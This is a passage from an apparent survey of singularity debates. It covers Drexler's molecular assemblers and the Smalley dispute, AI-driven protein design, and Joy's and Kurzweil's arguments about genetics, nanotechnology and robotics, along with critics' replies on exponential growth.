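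Errors are another difficulty. The 1992 design allows for up to one mistake in 100 million operations. At that rate, a replicator that placed a billion atoms one by one would have about ten in the wrong place. Some cells copy DNA with less than one error in 100 billion steps, but they have enzymes that check and correct the work. Similar equipment in an assembler would increase the number of atoms and the copying time.

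These difficulties would lengthen the doubling time, perhaps greatly, but growth could still be exponential. Joy most feared free-floating replicators, and Drexler later argued that industry had no use for them. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix instead proposed nanofactories, in which the molecular machines are fixed in place and cannot function outside the factory.

### How assemblers and AI would help each other

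Drexler expected that AI would first help engineers develop molecular machines sooner than they could by themselves, by inventing and testing designs. His main example was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had invented new electronic devices and designed the fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. Drexler thought automated engineering of this kind might be easier to build than a machine that could hold a human conversation.

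Assemblers would in turn build much better computers. Drexler imagines a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that thinks a million times faster than a brain. It would use 15 megawatts of power, need a large flow of cooling water, and do a year of an engineer's design work every ten seconds. Molecular machines could also examine a brain one cell at a time, which would make whole brain emulation more practical. In *The singularity is near*, Kurzweil (2005) also gives microscopic robots, or nanobots, a large part in joining minds to machines.

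Drexler was more confident about assemblers than about AI because he thought assemblers required only engineering, while human-level AI required new science and was therefore "beyond firm projection". But AI now does a good deal of engineering work, and nobody has yet built an assembler.

Drexler thought that assemblers alone would transform the economy by making computers, solar collectors and rocket engines from common materials with hardly any labour. But he expected the fastest change to come when AI and assemblers were improving each other. Technology would then make "a great upward leap" and, in many fields, stop at the limits set by natural law.

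Assemblers without AI may not change as much as Drexler hoped. Manufacturing makes up only about 15 per cent of the world economy. Cheap machines would lower costs in other industries too, but they would not create more land in London or more hours in a nurse's day. The assemblers would also need designs. A factory that copies itself only produces more factories of the same kind, so a person or a program would still have to work out how to make a better one.

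### A singularity without superintelligence

Some writers nevertheless use "singularity" for a transformation that molecular manufacturing could cause without superintelligence. One is the computer scientist John Storrs Hall. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as president in 2009 and 2010 of the Foresight Institute, a think tank founded to continue the analysis in Drexler's book. Hall probably wrote several unsigned posts on the institute's blog from about that time.

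The Foresight Institute's *What Foresight is about* describes the singularity as the second half of the information technology revolution, when the technology spreads to most physical and intellectual work. Economic growth would rise from roughly 5 per cent a year to between 70 and 100 per cent. This forecast is based on two earlier jumps in growth, by a factor of 250 with agriculture and 60 with the Industrial Revolution. The next factor might be 15, which would cut the time the economy takes to double from 15 years to one. The author admits that part of this reasoning is "a shot in the dark", and two jumps are weak evidence for a pattern.

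The argument about self-copying machines is stronger. The post points out that earlier jumps also relied on things that reproduce, such as crops and machine tools. It estimates that a nanofactory would need to copy itself only once every year and a half, some 47,000 times slower than Drexler's replicator. That rate would give growth of about 59 per cent a year, slightly less than the forecast. Because it could copy itself so slowly, a nanofactory could be bulky, pause for deliveries and stop to cool down, and still transform the economy.

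Whether the result counts as a singularity depends partly on the definition. The remark that Ulam recorded describes an end to human affairs as we know them, without mentioning a superhuman mind. An economy growing at 70 per cent a year could fit that description, since it would be 200 times larger after a decade. Vinge's definition excludes it, partly because nanotechnology alone would not solve the problem of design.

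The Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* partly answers that problem by arguing that design could keep up with production without a superhuman mind. Engineers already rely on software for systems that nobody could design with pencil and paper. The paper cites a program its author wrote in the 1990s, which designed a microprocessor from a description of the instructions it should execute. People were already beginning to stop calling such programs AI.

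However, the software would have to keep supplying new designs for a long time. If it could do so for an economy doubling every year or so, it would be doing most of the world's engineering, and it would be hard to deny that AI was driving the change. If it fell behind, people would have vast numbers of factories and too few new things to make in them, much like the glut that Vinge foresaw. Hall's usage makes sense as a claim about economic growth, but it does not show that nanotechnology could sustain that growth alone.

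### The dispute with Smalley

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky. A chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms, so a machine that controlled it completely would need a finger for each atom, and the fingers, themselves made of atoms, would not all fit. An atom might also bond to a finger and fail to come off.

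Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003, which the Foresight Institute published. He wrote that he had never proposed separate fingers for every atom. Enzymes and ribosomes work without such fingers, carrying out precise reactions by holding molecules in positions where ordinary chemical forces make them react.

That December, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented their letters in the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, which the Foresight Institute, which was on Drexler's side, treated as a concession. But Smalley used the point to object that the enzymes he knew worked in water, and that a machine based on them could not make steel or a crystal of silicon. He asked what other chemistry Drexler had in mind.

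Drexler answered that an assembler would not need enzymes or water. Its arm would bring a reactive molecule to a chosen place and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules away. Smalley thought this naive. He argued that pushing two molecules together does not make them react in the way one wants, because their atoms can move and rearrange in many ways, and a simple mechanical motion controls only a few of these movements.

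Commentators outside the exchange often favored Drexler. The New Atlantis judged in 2004 that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him since *Nanosystems*. Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, thought little in that book was likely to be very wrong. He admired its method, "exploratory engineering", which studies what known physical law permits without predicting when anyone will build it. The lack of a predicted date is a weakness in a debate about the singularity, since a machine can be possible and still take centuries to develop.

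Experiments had already shown that Smalley's last objection was too broad. In 2003 physicists at Osaka University used the tip of an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine needle, to pull a chosen silicon atom out of a crystal and put another into the gap by mechanical force alone. But they moved only one kind of atom, on one carefully prepared surface at a very low temperature, which is far short of what a general-purpose machine would have to do. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speed that such manufacturing might attain. This seems a fairer verdict than either man's, because neither Smalley's claim that assemblers are impossible nor Drexler's claim that good ones could be built had been established.

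### What people can build now

Scientists have been able to position single atoms since 1989, when researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Researchers can now also use a microscope needle to knock individual hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface, leaving reactive spots where other atoms attach. Michelle Simmons's group in Sydney used this method to make a transistor from a single phosphorus atom in 2012, and in 2025 her company described a quantum processor with 11 qubits (quantum bits). Zyvex Labs, a Texas company, has sold a machine since 2022 that draws lines less than a nanometre wide. All these tools are large and slow, and they pattern a surface rather than build a solid object.

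Chemists have come closer to imitating the ribosome. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester made a molecular machine in which a ring travels along a rod, picking up amino acids and joining them in order. The machine could run its built-in sequence only once and took hours to add each amino acid, while a ribosome adds several every second. At New York University, Nadrian Seeman's group made DNA structures that copy themselves, but the researchers had to supply ready-made pieces of DNA and guide the process by heating and cooling. None of these devices can make a copy of itself from simple ingredients.

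Researchers have done much less with diamond, the material that Drexler favoured. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes real research on building diamond-like structures mechanically from "diamondoid bacteria", which Yudkowsky and others have described as something a hostile AI might make. The essay objects to the phrase because readers could mistake it for an established scientific term.

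A lack of funding for molecular manufacturing may partly explain its slow progress. The United States launched a multi-billion-dollar nanotechnology programme in 2001, but according to *Engines of Creation 2*, a later edition of Drexler's book, the field grew partly by relabelling existing research. Most of the funds went to new materials and chemistry. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4*, the author guessed that a major effort could produce early prototypes of nanomachinery within a decade, but thought 2030 or even 2040 more likely because no one was expected to make that effort.

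### AI and the protein route

The first stage of Drexler's plan has gone much better than the second, largely thanks to AI. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Deep learning then changed protein design as well. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington who had spent decades designing new proteins.

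Much of this work aims to design binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target and might make useful drugs. A program such as RFdiffusion, from Baker's laboratory, starts with a random arrangement of amino acids and gradually turns it into a shape that fits the target. A second program chooses a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. A third predicts how the sequence will fold, so researchers can throw out the bad candidates before making the rest in a laboratory.

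These programs learned from protein data and do little else. OpenAI also began with a specialised model, GPT-4b micro. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* says it was trained on proteins and information about their evolution and function. In November 2026 the company reported that its general-purpose models could do some of the same work. According to *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the models design proteins by reasoning and writing code, and laboratory tests found evidence that their designs bound to all five targets.

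According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the protein shapes, and specialised models supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound their targets, compared with 19 per cent in a separate experiment reported in the original RFdiffusion paper. The researchers also redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new sequences (70 per cent) bound. This task was easier because it started from proteins that already worked.

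The specialised programs are still better at designing binders from scratch, at least by this comparison. The more important limitation for Drexler's plan is that a binder only has to stick to something, whereas an assembler also has to move, follow a program and make chemical bonds. Designers have started on these harder tasks. In 2022 Baker's group designed protein rings that turn around protein axles, though random jostling moves them and no motor drives them in one direction. In 2025 the group reported new enzymes that carry out a reaction in several steps. Nobody has yet used designed proteins to build a programmable machine out of tougher material.

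On this evidence, nanotechnology is so far a product of AI, in the sense used earlier, and has not triggered anything. This roughly matches the sequence Drexler described in 1986, in which automated design leads to molecular machines. It also fits the guess in *Nanotech and AI* that real nanotechnology would arrive about a decade after real AI. *The industrial explosion*, an essay about how AI might expand the physical economy, also puts nanotechnology at a late stage.

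It is harder to estimate how long the technology would take to develop. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* recommends defining a future technology exactly, stating what the AI can do, and then estimating how long that AI would need to develop it. For an assembler, much of that time depends on laboratory work. Drexler expected experiments to become quick once assemblers could build the apparatus in minutes, but whoever makes the first assembler will have to work without them. AI can propose thousands of designs in a day, but people or robots must still make the molecules and test which ones work.

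Nanotechnology would be a trigger if a working nanofactory led directly to much more powerful computers before AI could do most engineering. That seems unlikely now, given how far AI has come and how little anyone can yet build with molecular machines. Nanotechnology could more plausibly become an enabler later, if AI reached the limits of ordinary chips and further progress required something like Drexler's sapphire block.

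## Joy and Kurzweil: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil single out genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). Joy chose them in 2000 because he feared that they could wipe out humanity, and Kurzweil did so in 2005 because he expected them to defeat disease, poverty and eventually death. Their lists match partly because they had been arguing about the subject since 1998.

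### How the list passed between them

Joy dates his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil at a technology conference. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, who had invented a reading machine for the blind. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicted that people would gain near immortality by merging with robots. The passage that troubled Joy most described people who depend on machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide. Joy learned on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends.

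The following summer, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that circuits made from individual molecules had become practical. Joy had expected chips to stop improving in about 2010. He now thought they could improve for another thirty years, doubling in power about every 18 months, which would make the computers of 2030 a million times as powerful as those of 2000. He thought this would be enough for intelligent robots. He also expected the profits from molecular electronics to pay for other nanotechnology, and thought the breakthrough needed for Drexler's assemblers was likely within 20 years. Neither molecular computers nor assemblers arrived on that schedule.

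Kurzweil's 2005 book has a chapter called "GNR" (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics) and another on the promise and peril of GNR. In a few lines of praise for the cover, Joy noted that he and Kurzweil differed on the balance between promise and peril. But they agreed on at least one danger. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) mentions a *New York Times* article in which he and Joy criticised scientists for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

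### Joy's test: copying and knowledge

Joy compared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. He thought the new technologies were more dangerous because they can copy themselves and because people can use them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities.

Nuclear weapons meet neither of these conditions. A bomb explodes only once, and its makers need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to obtain. Chemical weapons do not multiply either, and making them has usually taken a large programme. Biological weapons used to require one too, although germs do multiply. Joy feared that genetic engineering would let a small group, or one angry biologist, design a plague.

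Software also copies itself easily, and its author needs little besides knowledge and a computer. But Joy, who had worked on computer networks for 25 years, left it out because he thought a runaway program could at worst disable machines and networks, while the other three technologies could do great damage in the physical world. Computing therefore appears on his list only as the mind of a robot. The distinction between disabling computers and doing physical harm has weakened as more of the physical world has come to depend on computers. In 2017, for example, a self-copying program called WannaCry forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

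Of Joy's three technologies, genetics comes closest to being dangerous through knowledge alone. In 2016 virologists at the University of Alberta built a horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA they had ordered by post for about $100,000. They relied on years of laboratory experience as well as knowledge, but they needed nothing like a uranium plant. Robots and nanotechnology are less convincing examples. A self-copying robot would need metals, chips and power, and an assembler would need a supply of prepared molecules. Knowledge alone could make them dangerous only after someone had built the first ones and whatever they needed to multiply.

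Joy was writing about extinction, and he selected technologies that can multiply, whether or not they improve. An engineered virus could end human affairs as we know them without speeding up technology at all. His list therefore fits the phrase that Ulam recorded, but only robots that design better robots have much to do with an intelligence explosion.

Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting research into the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He considered shields, such as an artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines, but feared that they might attack the living world they were meant to protect. He cited as a precedent the United States' decision to give up biological weapons and the international ban of 1972. The Soviet Union signed that ban but then secretly expanded its own programme. Joy accepted that verification would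 be harder for GNR, because companies rather than governments were developing the technologies and would want to keep their secrets.

In *Questions and Answers*, Kurzweil objects that broad relinquishment would deprive people of cures and drive research underground, leaving responsible scientists without the tools to defend against it. He prefers narrow limits, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and much more spending on defence. He proposed to the US Congress a crash programme for responding to new viruses.

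### Brown and Duguid's reply

John Seely Brown, who had directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and the social theorist Paul Duguid thought Joy had left society out of his predictions. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accused technological prophets of "tunnel vision", meaning that they followed one technology forward while ignoring everything around it. For example, in 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted homes heated by uranium and cars with nuclear engines the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century. By then there were about 100, because costs, protests, regulation and rival fuels all affected what people built.

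Genetic engineering had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years it had met similar resistance. European campaigners had held up modified crops, and food companies were rejecting grain that might contain StarLink, a modified maize. The firm that developed StarLink had earned less than $1 million from licensing it and faced costs of hundreds of millions. Brown and Duguid quoted a supporter who declared food biotechnology dead. This was wrong, since farmers now grow modified crops on about 200 million hectares, but public opposition has kept them out of most European fields.

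Their most direct answer to Joy was that nothing copies itself in isolation. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly runs out of hosts, and human hosts can also organise against it. Artificial replicators would at first be fragile and work only in conditions that engineers controlled, so people could stop them by changing those conditions.

Brown and Duguid compared Joy with Thomas Malthus, the economist who warned in 1798 that population would outgrow food. Malthus assumed that population doubles every 25 years, while food production grows by the same fixed amount in each such period. After two centuries, population would be 256 times as large and food production only nine times as large. By 2000, the population had actually grown about sixfold, and food production had kept up. Malthus had not foreseen better farming or smaller families. His forecast also helped to justify harsh treatment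 of the poor, and Brown and Duguid worried that exaggerated fears of technology could similarly lead to a loss of civil liberties.

Covid-19 provides some evidence for both sides. Scientists shared the virus's genome in January 2020 and had effective vaccines by the end of the year, much as Brown and Duguid would have expected from a network of laboratories. But by then the virus had spread around the world, and it killed many millions of people, so social brakes can work far too slowly to prevent a catastrophe even if they prevent extinction.

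Their argument that dangerous robots were unlikely has held up less well. They argued that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning ability and common sense of a five-year-old, and noted that experts at a 2000 conference had rated the chance of robots displacing humans at zero out of five. They described the machines of the time fairly, but treated those limits as a guide to the long term. Computers now hold fluent conversations and write complicated programs.

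### Kurzweil's test: becoming an information technology

Kurzweil chooses the same three because of the law of accelerating returns, by which each generation of a technology helps to build the next. For instance, engineers use today's computers to lay out chips that nobody could draw by hand. Success also attracts money, which pays for more researchers. When one method reaches its limits, researchers have a strong incentive to find another, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

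In *Questions and Answers*, Kurzweil says that information technologies double in power about once a year, by measures such as how much computing a dollar buys. That makes them about a thousand times more powerful in ten years and a million times in twenty. He says the overall rate of technological progress doubles more slowly, once a decade. A century contains ten doublings at that pace, so the twenty-first should bring 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much progress as the twentieth. He puts this at around 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The faster rate is easier to check because one can count calculations per dollar, while there is no agreed way to measure a "year of progress".

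A field advances at the faster rate once its practitioners can treat their material as information, using computers to read, copy, model and rewrite it. Genetics is the clearest example. The human genome has about 3.2 billion letters, each one of four kinds and so carrying two bits, which makes about 800 million bytes in all. Kurzweil estimated that removing the repetition would reduce this to between 30 and 100 million bytes, about the size of an ordinary computer program in 2005. Researchers had found drugs by trying substances until one worked, which he compared to early humans picking up useful stones. Once they understood the body's chemical pathways, they would instead design drugs for particular tasks.

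Nanotechnology would extend the same control to other matter, by using factories that turn digital designs into objects. Robotics would extend it to thought. Kurzweil stresses that by "robotics" he means AI that exceeds human intelligence, with or without a body.

The test is a very permissive way to choose drivers. Kurzweil wrote that everything of importance would eventually be essentially information technology, in which case every important technology would pass. He counts solar power, for example, as something nanotechnology will make cheap. His three technologies are better understood by what he wanted information to control: living cells, physical objects and intelligence.

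### Three revolutions and why R comes first

Kurzweil expected the revolutions to overlap, each solving problems left by the one before and creating a new danger. Genetics would overcome most disease but allow terrorists to design viruses. Nanotechnology would protect people from those viruses but might produce machines that multiplied out of control. Strong AI could deal with the machines, but there would be no fourth technology to protect people from a hostile AI.

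| Revolution | Expected benefit | New danger | Kurzweil's dates in 2005 and 2006 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | An end to most disease and slower ageing | Engineered viruses | Peak in the 2010s, with full effects across society by 2020 | Cheap sequencing and some gene therapies, but no cure for most common diseases |
| Nanotechnology | Nearly any product on demand; bodies better than biological ones | Self-copying machines | Full molecular manufacturing about 2025; brain nanobots about 2030 | No assembler and no nanobots in human brains |
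| Robotics (strong AI) | Intelligence to solve the remaining problems | Hostile superintelligence | Human-level AI about 2029; singularity in 2045 | Dates not yet reached, but AI is far ahead of nanotechnology |

Kurzweil ranked robotics above genetics and nanotechnology because he considered intelligence "the most powerful 'force' in the universe". He argued that a sufficiently advanced intelligence can foresee and overcome obstacles. Nanotechnology is powerful but not necessarily intelligent, so people could at least try to manage it, whereas he thought nobody could control a superintelligence.

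Kurzweil also made a numerical argument in *Reinventing humanity*. He put the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which gives 10²⁶ for roughly ten billion people. Genetic engineering would hardly change either number, while the capacity of machines would keep doubling, so machines would eventually pass all human brains combined. He expected this well before the mid-2040s.

Kurzweil allowed about fifteen years between human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Unlike some writers on runaway AI, he did not expect an intelligence explosion as soon as a machine matched an average person. He argued that a hundred people picked at random from a shopping mall would make little progress at improving human intelligence. A hundred scientists and engineers would do better, and a million of them thinking at high speed would do better still.

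In this account, R triggers the singularity. N would help produce R by supplying faster hardware, and nanobots to scan the brain so that AI researchers could copy its methods. Kurzweil expected full nanotechnology to arrive about four years before strong AI. G's role is less clear. Better health would give scientists longer careers, but nothing in the path to strong AI depends on gene therapy. Its main purpose is to keep people alive until N and R arrive. Kurzweil and his doctor, Terry Grossman, describe three "bridges" to a radically longer life: present medical knowledge, biotechnology and nanotechnology. In 2005 Kurzweil was taking 250 supplement pills a day in the hope of reaching the second bridge.

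The claim about intelligence is the weakest part of the ranking. It is true only by definition that an intelligence "sufficiently advanced" to overcome any obstacle will do so. Some obstacles, such as the clinical trials mentioned earlier, consist mostly of waiting, and greater intelligence may do little to shorten the wait.

### Do exponentials last?

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected that nothing grows exponentially for long. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Its simplest form is

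X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here X is the quantity at time t, M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when X reaches M/2, and a sets the steepness. The number of rabbits in a fenced field grows this way, as do sales of a successful new product.

Early on, an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. Modis calculated that the exponential is about 15 per cent higher than the S-curve by the time the S-curve reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, which he took as roughly the point where the two can be told apart. Kurzweil uses the term "knee" for the stage at which growth starts to look explosive, but a true exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves whenever the scale of the graph changes. If the knee is defined as the point where growth begins to affect society seriously, it came at 7 to 13 per cent of the ceiling in the cases Modis studied. That leaves room for at most a fourteenfold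 increase, which is far too little for a singularity.

Modis reports two answers from Kurzweil. First, growth will level off, but only after the singularity. Second, each technology follows its own S-curve, and a new technology takes over when the old one slows, so the whole series stays exponential. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing data points to fit the curves he wanted, Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument* that adding more computers to the graph only made this "cascade" of S-curves clearer. Modis answered that a cascade has a ceiling too, because the small S-curves together form a larger one.

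Modis is right that a ceiling exists, but early data cannot show where it is. Suppose two S-curves both have a growth rate of a = 0.1. The first reaches half its ceiling of 100 in year 50, and the second reaches half its ceiling of 10,000 in year 96. Both stand at about 0.67 in year 0. In year 20 they are at 4.7 and 5.0, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. By year 100 the first has levelled off near 100, while the second is close to 6,000.

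His own forecasts suffered from this problem. He used American oil as an example of growth nearing its limit, but drillers then learned to extract oil from shale, and production rose to new records. This looks much like one of Kurzweil's cascades. Modis also expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold from its 2012 level. Nvidia's largest graphics chips went from about 7 billion transistors in 2012 to 80 billion in 2022, an elevenfold increase. But each doubling took nearly three years instead of two, so he was right that the pace would slow.

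Kurzweil's forecasts for computing were also too high. In *Questions and Answers*, he predicted that $1,000 would buy 10 quadrillion calculations a second by 2020. A popular Nvidia graphics card of that year cost $700 and did about 30 trillion ordinary calculations a second, so his forecast per dollar was about 230 times too high. He noted that some estimates of the computing needed to match the brain were a hundred times lower, and by that standard he was off by a factor of about two. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he calculated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is a little over 13 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months, whereas yearly doubling would have given a factor of about 260,000.

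The writer Kevin Kelly objected instead that a smooth exponential looks the same everywhere, so the singularity always seems near. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil used the Internet as a counterexample. When its predecessor, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 to 20,000 computers, only a few thousand scientists cared. The growth from 10 million to 20 million had the same shape on the graph, but it changed the world. This is a good reply, since a steady trend can cross an important threshold. But the curve does not show where the threshold is, so locating it requires another argument.

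### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that Kurzweil had underestimated the difficulty of software. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* describes their *MIT Technology Review* article as cautionary. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI requires software as well as fast computers. They saw three ways to get that software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create an equivalent from scratch. They thought that none was likely to succeed by 2045.

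Allen and Greaves doubt the first route because of the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they find more parts and interactions, need more specialised knowledge, and have to revise their theories more often. Progress therefore becomes harder, even if computers are improving exponentially. Allen and Greaves compared the brain to a bird. Even with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, one could not simulate its flight without knowing how all the parts work together.

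Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the book whose title he was mocking. Kurzweil's main answer to arguments like Allen's is that the genome limits the complexity of the brain's design. He argues that if the compressed genome takes up less than 100 million bytes, the brain must contain a great deal of repetition, and scientists need only discover the basic patterns. But a small genome can produce a complicated brain, because it does not list the brain's connections. They develop through chemistry, growth and experience, and researchers would have to understand or imitate that process to get from the genome to the brain.

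Neither side's predictions have held up well over the past fifteen years. Kurzweil expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and neuroscientists are nowhere near that goal, which is consistent with the complexity brake. Yet AI has advanced very quickly, because developers took Allen and Greaves's third route and trained large neural networks on text and other data. The brake on understanding natural systems does not apply in the same way to building machines, because engineers can often make a machine work before anyone fully understands it.

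### Moore's law outside computing

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, doubted that progress was speeding up at all. He compared his life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and during her life child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had mainly seen the growth of computing.

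Kurzweil would answer that people's impressions are a poor guide because exponential growth looks like a straight line over a short period, and that the largest changes come late. But this answer cannot rule out Nordmann's explanation that computing improved exponentially while most other things did not.

Nordmann's stronger objection is that Kurzweil and his allies apply Moore's law to fields where it has not been shown to hold. Semiconductor companies kept to Moore's law partly by adopting it as a plan and spending heavily to meet it. Nothing guarantees a similar result in biology or medicine. A device that takes many more measurements from a drop of blood gives doctors more data, but they already had more than they could use.

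His other example was communication between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send two bits a minute to a computer by thought, and by 2006 they could send 40, enough for five letters, or about one word. Enthusiasts extended the trend and predicted communication as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann dismissed this as fantastic, because sending each bit took great concentration. The woman in the 2023 Stanford study mentioned earlier reached 62 words a minute, much better than he seems to have expected. But the researchers used a different method, placing electrodes in her brain and decoding her attempts to speak. The rate had doubled about every 11 months between 2002 and 2006, but after that each doubling took nearly three years.

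### The record of genetics

The falling cost of sequencing DNA supports Kurzweil's claim that biology has become an information technology. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $14 million in October 2005, the month after his book came out, and about $1,250 ten years later. The price halved every nine months on average, faster than he predicted for information technology in general.

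Most of that fall followed the arrival, in about 2008, of machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Progress then slowed sharply, and the price took more than five years to halve to the institute's May 2022 figure of $525. Since then, companies have announced machines that they say can sequence a genome for $200 or even $80, excluding the other costs of the work. The record looks like a series of S-curves, as Kurzweil said, but they came at irregular intervals. Anyone who had extended the trend from 2015 would have expected a genome to cost only a few dollars by 2022.

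Treatment has not improved as much as the price of reading DNA has fallen. In *Questions and Answers*, Kurzweil forecast that the biotechnology revolution would peak in the 2010s, when doctors would be able to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing. He was right about several of the methods. The first drug based on RNA interference, which switches off a chosen gene, received US approval in 2018. A treatment that edits the genes of patients with sickle-cell disease followed in 2023, at a list price of $2.2 million. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug that they and their colleagues had taken about six months to design for his mutation.

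These are major achievements, but they help few people so far. Heart disease, cancer and Alzheimer's disease still kill millions every year, and American life expectancy rose by less than two years between 2005 and 2024, to about 79. *Reinventing humanity* quotes an estimate that preventing half of medically preventable conditions would extend life expectancy to more than 150 years.

Torcetrapib, one of the drugs in Kurzweil's book, shows why designing a treatment is harder than reading a genome. Pfizer was spending a record $1 billion to test the drug, which raises "good" cholesterol by blocking an enzyme. It had the intended effect on cholesterol, but Pfizer stopped the main trial in December 2006 because more patients were dying with the drug than without it. Researchers had understood one pathway but missed the drug's other effects on the body. Kurzweil also looked forward to turning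 off a gene that makes fat cells store calories, so that people could eat freely and stay thin. Effective weight-loss drugs did arrive, but the most successful ones imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite.

For a long time, drug development generally showed the opposite of accelerating returns. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this "Eroom's law", reversing the name "Moore". The decline has since levelled off, but nothing close to yearly doubling has replaced it. Covid-19 vaccines came much faster. Moderna settled on a design within days of seeing the virus's genome and began a human trial 63 days later. Most of the remaining time went on testing the vaccine in people, which better computers could not replace.

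Progress against ageing has been especially slow. Kurzweil quoted the biologist Aubrey de Grey, who expected scientists to produce thoroughly rejuvenated mice within ten years and human treatments five to ten years after that. In 2025 a German group reported that two existing drugs together extended the lives of mice by about 30 per cent. The effect was large, but the mice still grew old, and no regulator has approved a drug to slow ageing in humans.

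### Nanobots and the dates that moved

Kurzweil expected nanobots the size of blood cells to destroy germs, repair DNA and join the brain's neurons to computers. In a dialogue in his 2005 book, he told an imaginary reader that they would arrive in 20 to 25 years, between 2024 and 2029. In *Reinventing humanity*, he predicted that nanobots would expand the mind by about 2030, and that nanotechnology in general would have obvious and widespread effects by the mid to late 2020s.

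No one has such machines in their brain. In December 2025 researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described what they called the smallest fully programmable autonomous robots. Each carries a tiny computer and sensors and swims using an electric field, but at about 200 micrometres wide, the width of 25 red blood cells side by side, it is too big to pass through a capillary. A group at MIT has made much smaller electronic devices, which immune cells carried through the blood of mice to an inflamed part of the brain. Under infrared light, the devices stimulated nearby neurons. They might one day treat disease, but they do not compute, repair cells or exchange thoughts with a computer.

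In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil still expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, his most famous dates, but he changes his timeline for nanotechnology. The book describes the 2020s as the decade for combining AI with biotechnology, and the 2030s and 2040s as the time for developing and perfecting nanotechnology. He now expects nanobots to connect the brain to the cloud in the 2030s, a prediction he repeated at MIT in October 2025. He has also postponed his date for overcoming ageing, and now expects people to reach "longevity escape velocity" around the early 2030s, meaning that medical progress will add at least a year to life expectancy for each year that passes.

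Kurzweil no longer organizes the book around the three revolutions. AI has its own chapter near the beginning, while biotechnology and nanotechnology share a chapter on health, where much of the progress comes from AI. The change seems sensible, given how research on proteins has developed. In 2005 Kurzweil thought that supercomputers would soon predict how proteins fold by simulating the forces between their atoms, but the breakthrough came from AlphaFold, which learned from known proteins. AI, which Kurzweil counts as part of robotics, has begun to drive progress in genetics. It may have to do the same for nanotechnology, which he had expected to come first.

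The new order makes Kurzweil's date for the singularity less secure than his 2029 date for human-level AI. A computer in a data centre could fulfil the 2029 forecast, but he has always described the singularity as a merger in which people expand their own minds with machine intelligence. That merger also needs billions of tiny machines that can safely enter the brain. If they are late, AI could advance beyond human understanding while people remain as they are.

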